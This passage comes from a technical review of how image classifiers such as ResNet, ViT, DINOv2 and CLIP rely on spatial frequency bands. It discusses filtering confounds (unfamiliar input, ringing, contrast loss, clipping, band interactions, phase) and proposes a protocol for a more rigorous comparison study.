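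A second test removed one diagonal at a time from the test images, without retraining. Removing the lowest few caused most of the loss in accuracy, and the paper concludes that the networks base most of their decisions on them. This test underestimates reliance on texture, because a 224-pixel image has 447 diagonals and neighbouring ones carry similar information. A network could depend heavily on a hundred of them together and still lose almost no accuracy when any one is removed.

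On CIFAR-10, the contributions were spread more evenly across the lower half of the spectrum. The small size of its images, which are 32 pixels wide, doesn't explain the difference, because shrinking the ground photographs from 224 to 56 pixels made their contributions less even, raising that of the lowest component from 28% to 47%.

Removing low frequencies also improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. Some of that gain came from deleting much of the fog itself, because the experimenters filtered the images after adding the fog. A test on NICO++, which contains photographs of the same objects against different backgrounds, avoids this problem. In that test, a ResNet-50 trained on some backgrounds and tested on others gained 8% in one case and 4% in another.

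The benefit of removing low frequencies depends on the dataset and on what the model has already learned. On galaxies and satellite images, removing them lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1% but raised it on corrupted images by 3% to 7%, so low frequencies were useful for the clean images. With frozen encoders on the ground dataset, DINOv2 gained up to 1.5% and DINOv3's accuracy stayed level at first. CLIP lost accuracy sharply, which shows that it relied on low frequencies, but the study only counts this reliance as a shortcut if removing them improves accuracy.

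### Averages over datasets and classes

Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, with the same basic augmentations on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Smoothing away texture barely affected the networks trained on everyday photographs but substantially harmed those trained on aerial and satellite images. The medical networks depended more on colour. These tests changed features rather than frequency bands, and some of the networks for everyday photographs had been pretrained on ImageNet.

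Burgert and colleagues altered only the test images in their aerial experiments, whereas the June 2026 study retrained its networks after each change, so those networks could learn to use other features. This difference may explain why the aerial results appear to conflict with the June finding that high frequencies hardly matter in texture tasks.

A network can adapt when its training data lack a frequency band. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) removed the low frequencies from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained a ResNet-18 on what was left. The network reached 98.71% accuracy using high frequencies that networks trained on the original digits had ignored. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) measured how small a change in each band could alter a network's answer. Networks for MNIST and ImageNet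 were sensitive mainly to low frequencies, while those for CIFAR-10 were sensitive across the spectrum. This comparison is less direct because the architectures also differed between datasets.

Even large collections of general photographs have distinctive content in both bands. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a network learned to tell which of three such collections a picture came from. It was right 82.0% of the time on full images, 79.2% with only high frequencies and 70.4% with only low ones, compared with about 33% for guessing.

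The stable encoder profiles in *HAFI-VLM* describe token-grid frequency, not the image frequencies a model uses, so they aren't evidence against the training data affecting which image frequencies those are.

If the useful band varies this much between datasets, a filtering result on ImageNet reflects the dataset as well as the architecture. The result is also an average over 1,000 classes, which can hide large differences between them. The class counts in the 2025 search imply that ResNet18's average accuracy was between 8% and 18% on the filtered images, which kept only 5% of the frequencies. For the class "window screen", however, ResNet18 was right on 94% of the filtered images and only 66% of the full ones. ResNet50 and ViT-B behaved similarly.

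The rest of the photograph seems to make this class harder to recognize, perhaps because a window screen usually has a garden or a room behind it. The mask itself may also produce the label, since the search picks the best of thousands of masks, and one that keeps a few scattered frequencies can leave a mesh-like pattern on any picture. The 2023 study checked for this by counting how many images of other classes received the same label, but the ImageNet results don't include that count.

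## What the experiments measure differently, and the confounds that limit them

Two frequency experiments on the same network can give results that seem to conflict but are both correct, because the experiments often measure different things. The table sorts the main experiments by whether they test sufficiency (the network works with the band alone), necessity (the network fails without the band), sensitivity (disturbing the band harms performance) or decodability (a probe can read the band from the features).

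| Experiment | Change | Measurement | Frequency | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, low-pass test | Removed high frequencies from test images | Accuracy | Image | Sufficiency of the low band, necessity of the high band |
| Bai and colleagues, high-pass test | Removed low frequencies from test images | Accuracy | Image | Sufficiency of the high band, necessity of the low band |
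| Subramanian and colleagues | Added noise in one octave | Noise strength at 50% accuracy | Image | Sensitivity |
| Park and Kim, noise test | Added noise in a tenth of the frequency range | Accuracy | Image | Sensitivity |
| Shao and colleagues (2021) | Added one band of an adversarial perturbation | Accuracy | Image | Sensitivity |
| Park and Kim, feature maps | None | Amplitude at each layer | Token grid | None of the four (describes the features) |
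| Kitessa and Zhao | None | Correlation of predicted and true band energy | Image | Decodability |
| *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* | Removed low frequencies and fitted a new probe | Accuracy of the probe | Image | Sufficiency of the high band |
| *Same Answer, Different Representations* | Removed one end of the spectrum from a vision-language model's input | Cutoff at which the answer changed | Image | Necessity of the removed band |
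| *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* | Removed low frequencies and retrained the network | Accuracy | Image | Sufficiency of the remaining frequencies |
| Wang and colleagues, shortcut search | Removed all but 5% of frequencies | Accuracy for each class | Image | Sufficiency |

### Which contradictions are real

Several results seem to contradict each other only if the last two columns are ignored. Researchers describe self-attention as a low-pass filter on the token grid. This is compatible with DINOv3 keeping 65% of its accuracy on images with nothing below 32 cycles, because those frequencies were removed from the pixels. ViT-B did poorly on high-pass images, but high-frequency waves easily disturbed it. Both can be true of one network because the first test measures whether high frequencies are sufficient for recognition, and the second measures how sensitive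 the network is to them.

CLIP and DINOv2 also look alike in one study and different in another. Kitessa and Zhao found that band energy was similarly accessible from the two models' CLS tokens. In the other study, a new probe on high-pass images was 12.8 points more accurate with DINOv2 than with CLIP. But the first study predicted the amount of fine detail in a photograph, while the second predicted its class.

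Subramanian and colleagues note that filtering letters and masking them with noise also gave different results in an earlier study of human letter recognition. That makes it less surprising that blurring made a network's errors more like people's, even though it removed the frequencies where noise most impairs human recognition.

Park and Kim's noise test separated a transformer from a ResNet, but Subramanian and colleagues found no clear split between transformers and convolutional networks. Both groups added band-limited noise to the pixels and measured accuracy, so their results on sensitivity contradict each other. The studies differed in their training recipes, frequency bands, number of classes and use of colour. Running both procedures on the same networks would show which difference matters.

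### Filtered images are unfamiliar

A high-pass filtered photograph is a flat grey field with thin lines on it. A network trained on ordinary photographs has never processed anything like it, and its early layers may produce values outside the range its later layers were trained on. Low accuracy could mean that the remaining band has too little information, or only that the input is unlike the training images.

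The obvious control is to train a network on images filtered in the same way. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (not the Zhang behind FastDINOv2) did this in their 2024 paper, *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained MobileNetV1, a small CNN, from scratch on ImageNet for each filter and compared it with a standard network trained on full images. Both networks score about 73.2% when the images keep nearly all frequencies.

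| Frequencies kept (cycles per image) | Standard network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| 0–25 | 29.3% | 66.5% |
| 0–65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| 15 and above | 19.9% | 71.5% |
| 45 and above | 0.8% | 68.1% |
| 105–120 | 0.1% | 52.8% |

(The caption in the paper has the standard network seeing full images, but the text and the numbers show that it saw filtered ones.)

In the last row, the standard network scored 0.1% on the band between 105 and 120 cycles, which is what guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes. A network trained on that band was right more than half the time, even though people can hardly recognise anything in such images. The band therefore contains information that helps identify the class, though anyone who had tested only the standard network might have concluded that it doesn't.

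Retraining shows whether an architecture can learn the task from a frequency band, not what the original network uses. Fitting a new classifier to a frozen encoder, as *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* did, is an intermediate test, because it keeps the encoder's features and changes only the decision boundaries. If the new classifier fails but retraining succeeds, ordinary training didn't produce features that work on this input. If retraining fails too, either the band has too little information or the architecture can't learn from it.

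The main gap is in the choice of architecture. Zhang and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 and three sizes of Swin on filtered images, but they retrained only MobileNetV1, so their results don't show what a vision transformer could learn from a narrow band of high frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* retrained two small ViTs at each filter setting, but on datasets such as tissue scans and ground surfaces rather than on ImageNet.

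That study also warns that a network can behave unpredictably when its test images were processed differently from its training images, such as by JPEG compression. Its own test of single frequency components has this weakness because it removes the components only from the test images.

Zhang and colleagues found that, with retraining, most classes reached similar accuracy in every narrow band. A network that relies on the class-specific bands described earlier, such as one that recognises zebras from a few frequencies, may therefore not be using equally good evidence elsewhere in the spectrum.

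### Ringing, contrast and clipping

Masks of ones and zeros cut off the spectrum abruptly, which causes ringing, or ripples beside every strong edge. A sharp edge, like the dark and light bars described earlier, is a sum of many waves. The higher-frequency waves cancel the ripples that the lower-frequency waves would leave on either side, so the ripples appear when a mask removes the higher frequencies.

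At a border between a dark region and one that is 100 grey levels brighter, the largest ripple from a sharp low-pass mask overshoots by about 9 levels. Raising the cutoff makes the ripples narrower but hardly reduces the overshoot. With a cutoff of 32 cycles on a 224-pixel image, the ripples are about 7 pixels apart, and a network could easily respond to them as if they were texture. A sharp high-pass mask also produces ripples, which turn one outline into several parallel lines.

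A mask that falls gradually from one to zero avoids most of the ringing, but it lets through some of the neighbouring band, so the cutoff is less exact. Running both masks is the best check, because a result that appears only with the sharp mask may be due to ringing.

Filtering also changes contrast, and by very different amounts at the two ends of the spectrum. Frequencies from 32 cycles upwards have about 10% of the pixel variance in an ImageNet photograph, so a high-pass filter at that cutoff reduces the standard deviation of the pixels to about a third. For the band from 105 to 120 cycles, it falls to less than a tenth. Some of the standard MobileNetV1's failure on that band may therefore come from faint input. (Leaving out input normalisation caused a similar problem in the noise experiments.)

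*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* restores the average contrast of filtered images by recomputing the training set's mean and standard deviation after each filter. This works well when the network is retrained. For a network trained on ordinary images, a safer control is to lower the contrast of intact photographs by the same factor as the filter does and measure how much accuracy drops, because stretching a high-pass image to full contrast would make its fine detail about three times stronger than in any normal photograph.

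Clipping happens when a filtered or noisy pixel falls outside the range from black to white. High-pass images have a mean of zero, so about half their pixels are negative unless the average grey level is added back, and saving them as ordinary image files turns those pixels black. Noise can also cause clipping. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 pushes a pixel at 0.1 below zero about 27% of the time. Subramanian and colleagues used 20% contrast, which might narrow the brightness range to between 0.4 and 0.6. The same noise would then clip even the darkest pixel less than 1% of the time.

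Clipping is a particular problem for frequency experiments because it is nonlinear, so it adds power to bands that the experimenter meant to leave alone. Zhang and colleagues ran into this when they restricted adversarial perturbations to one band, and taking the gradient's sign caused leakage too. They built a second version that rescales the gradient without clipping or taking its sign, which kept the perturbation within its band.

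### Bands of equal width

Bands of equal width hold unequal power, so the retraining experiment also lets us compare a band's power with its usefulness. Zhang and colleagues used bands 15 cycles wide. The table shows their results alongside each band's share of the non-DC power, estimated from the exponent of 2.46 reported for ImageNet.

| Band (cycles per image) | Estimated share of power | Standard network | Retrained network |
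|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 80% | 11.4% | 58.6% |
| 15–30 | 9% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| 30–45 | 4% | 0.3% | 59.8% |
| 45–60 | 2% | 0.2% | 59.5% |
| 60–75 | 2% | 0.2% | 58.7% |
| 75–90 | 1% | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| 90–105 | 1% | 0.2% | 56.2% |
| 105–120 | under 1% | 0.1% | 52.8% |

Power falls about a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, while the accuracy of the retrained networks changes by only 7 points, so power is evidently a poor guide to how much a band reveals about the class. One reason may be that the higher bands make up for the low power of each coefficient by having more of them, almost 9,000 in the highest band compared with about 700 in the lowest.

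No choice of bands equalises both the power and the number of coefficients. Octave bands have roughly equal power but different numbers of coefficients, while bands with equal numbers of coefficients would put nearly all the power in the lowest-frequency band. The practical solution is to report each band's power and coefficient count, and to repeat the test with a second set of bands. If two models rank the same way with both sets, the choice of bands is unlikely to explain the ranking.

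### Resizing and patch size

Frequency cutoffs can be given in cycles per image, which measures detail relative to the picture, or in cycles per pixel, which measures it relative to the pixel grid. The two are interchangeable only when image size is fixed. At 32 cycles per image, a wave is 7 pixels long in a 224-pixel image and 10.5 pixels long in a 336-pixel one. Keeping the cutoff constant in cycles per image therefore preserves the same details of the pictured object when the image is resized, but changes their size relative to the network's filters. Keeping it constant in cycles per pixel preserves the relation to the filters instead.

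For a vision transformer, the number of cycles per patch also matters. A wave of 32 cycles per image repeats 2.3 times across each patch in ViT-B/16, 2.0 times in DINOv2 with its 14-pixel patches, and 4.6 times in CLIP ViT-B/32. The same filter therefore removes different frequencies relative to each model's patch embedding, so a difference between two models could come from patch size alone.

The order of processing can shift the cutoff too. Experimenters commonly resize ImageNet photographs to 256 pixels and then crop them to 224. A cutoff of 32 cycles per image before the crop becomes 28 after it, because the crop keeps seven eighths of the width. Filtering after the crop avoids this shift.

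Resizing images can change which frequencies a network uses, even when frequency is measured in cycles per image. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, shrinking the tissue scans from 224 to 112 and then 56 pixels raised the contribution of the lowest-frequency component from 24% to 33% and then 35%. That component is the average colour, which resizing barely alters. Its contribution likely rose because the smaller images had less fine detail for the network to use.

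The size of the transform block makes a similar difference. The study usually applied the cosine transform to the whole image, but also tried applying it to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The lowest-frequency component of each block is the block's average, so together these averages form a 28 × 28 thumbnail of the image. Deleting these averages removes most of the coarse layout. Smaller blocks did less to correct the reliance on low frequencies, possibly because this deletion also removed useful structure.

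### Bands interact

Removing one frequency band at a time can misstate how much each contributes to accuracy. Suppose a network's accuracy is 80% with both bands, 60% with only the low band, 30% with only the high band, and 0% with neither (hypothetical numbers that ignore lucky guesses). Removing the low band lowers accuracy by 50 points and removing the high band lowers it by 20, for a total of 70 rather than 80. Adding the accuracies for each band alone gives 90. Both totals are off by 10 because either band can supply the same 10 points, which are missed when one band is removed and counted twice when each is tested alone.

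The Shapley average, which comes from the economics of dividing a group's earnings among its members, is a common way to share out the total. Start with a blank image and add the bands in every possible order, noting how much accuracy rises when each one arrives. A band's score is its average rise:

$$\text{low}=\tfrac12\big[(60-0)+(80-30)\big]=55,\qquad \text{high}=\tfrac12\big[(30-0)+(80-60)\big]=25$$

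These scores do add up to 80. But 55 isn't the result of any experiment. The low band is worth 60 points by itself and 50 when the high band is already there. The average also hides whether the bands duplicate or complete each other. The MobileNetV1 results show how much this can matter, with the boundary between low and high at 15 cycles:

| Network | Low only | High only | Both | Shapley score, low | Shapley score, high | Both minus the sum of each alone |
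|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | 60 | 30 | 80 | 55 | 25 | −10 |
| Standard MobileNetV1 | 11.4 | 19.9 | 73.2 | 32 | 41 | +42 |
| MobileNetV1 retrained for each filter | 58.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 30 | 43 | −57 |

The Shapley scores in the last two rows are nearly the same, even though the standard network needs both bands to do well and, after retraining, either band is nearly enough. The last row combines three separately trained networks, so it describes the information in the photographs rather than what one network relies on. The middle row may exaggerate the need for both bands, because unfamiliar input also lowers the scores for each band alone. Publishing the accuracy for every combination of bands alongside the averages would let readers see the difference. This requires a lot of computation with narrow bands, since 12 of them have 4,096 combinations.

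In an example from Zhang and colleagues, MobileNetV3-Large and Swin-T gave several species of spider the same label when shown only low frequencies. As higher frequencies were restored, the predictions moved to the correct species. The paper concludes that high frequencies dominate when the two bands conflict. A simpler reading is that a blurred spider could be any of these species, and the fine detail distinguishes them.

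The paper also reports that some classes lost accuracy as high frequencies returned. This can happen even if the added detail helps the network overall. If a network labels every blurred spider as species A, it scores 100% on species A and 0% on the others. With more detail, it can tell the species apart but will sometimes mistake A for B, so accuracy on A falls while accuracy on spiders as a whole rises.

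### What amplitude masks miss

A mask keeps or deletes a wave's amplitude and phase together. If accuracy falls, the network may have relied on the amount of fine detail or on its location. A network that recognises lawns by their amount of texture and one that recognises cats by the position of their whiskers could both fail on the same blurred images.

In *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) separated phase from amplitude to test over 150 models. Using 5,000 ImageNet images, they combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another and measured how often a model's answer matched the image that supplied the phases. More accurate models matched it more often, and transformers did so somewhat more than CNNs, but even the best models reached only about half of human performance. Models that matched the phase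 image more often were also more likely to choose shape over texture when the two conflicted.

The same study has a second measure, based on attribution maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influence a model's answer. Garity and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to each heat map, found the share of energy $\bar E(\omega)$ at each frequency $\omega$, and calculated the average frequency:

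$$\Lambda=\sum_{\omega}\omega\,\bar E(\omega)$$

A map with half its energy at 4 cycles and half at 20 would score 12. More accurate models had lower scores, and transformers scored slightly lower than CNNs of equal accuracy. Garity and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on low-frequency features.

However, like a token-grid channel that responds to fur, a heat map can vary slowly even when the evidence behind it is fine detail. If every part of a dog's coat matters equally, the map may be a smooth, dog-shaped patch with a low score. A raw gradient can reflect the frequency of the evidence more closely, because it can contain the pattern the network responds to, but this link weakens if the method uses absolute values or averages over neighbouring pixels.

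Garity and colleagues also suggest that better models focus on low-frequency phases. The experiment can't establish this, because it swapped the phases at every frequency. The conclusion combines two separate trends, one in heat maps and one in phase-swapped images. Phase-swapped images are also unfamiliar, so accurate models may just perform better on unfamiliar images.

A more specific test would scramble the phases in one band while leaving its amplitudes and all other bands unchanged. If accuracy stays high, it depends only on the amount of detail in the band. If accuracy drops as far as it does when the band is deleted, it depends on how that detail is arranged. The random phase shifts must be the same for red, green and blue to keep the colours aligned, and opposite at $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$ to keep the pixel values real.

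### A protocol for a stronger study

A study that dealt with all of these problems could compare ViT-B/16 with a ConvNeXt of similar size on ImageNet. Three frequency bands would be enough: up to 7 cycles per image (the limit of ViT-B/16's token grid), 7 to 28, and above 28. If transformers use fine detail less well, ViT-B/16 should do worse than the ConvNeXt on the top band under every training recipe, both before and after fitting a new classifier.

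1. Train both architectures on the same images, each with a recipe designed for transformers and one designed for CNNs, and repeat every run with three random seeds. This separates the architecture from the recipe and shows how much results vary by chance.
2. Resize and crop first, filter last, and give every cutoff in cycles per image, per pixel and per patch. Adding a ViT with 32-pixel patches would show whether patch size shifts the result.
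3. Filter with both sharp and gradual masks to detect ringing. Restore the average colour after high-pass filtering, and pass the pixel values directly to the network without clipping them.
4. Report the power and number of coefficients in each band, and repeat the main comparison with different boundaries. Test intact photographs at the reduced contrast of each filtered set, so that faint input doesn't pass for missing information.
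5. Test all eight combinations of the three bands, including none, and publish all eight accuracies. This measures how the bands interact.
6. For each combination, test the original network, the same network with a new classifier, and a network retrained from scratch. This is the control for unfamiliar images. With one recipe it requires 36 extra training runs (six filtered combinations, two architectures and three seeds), so a 100-class subset may be more realistic.
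7. Scramble the phases in one band at a time while keeping the amplitudes, to separate the arrangement of detail from its amount.
8. Add noise in the same three bands, with its power set to a fixed fraction of the photograph's own power in each. Comparing this with step 5 separates sensitivity to a band from use of its content.
9. Fit linear probes at several layers to predict the signed coefficients in each band as well as the energy, and fit the same probes to an untrained network. Energy alone says little about content, and the untrained network shows how much of the score comes without any learning.
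10. Report every result by class, and repeat the study on a dataset in which texture defines the classes. An average over ImageNet can hide classes that depend on opposite ends of the spectrum.
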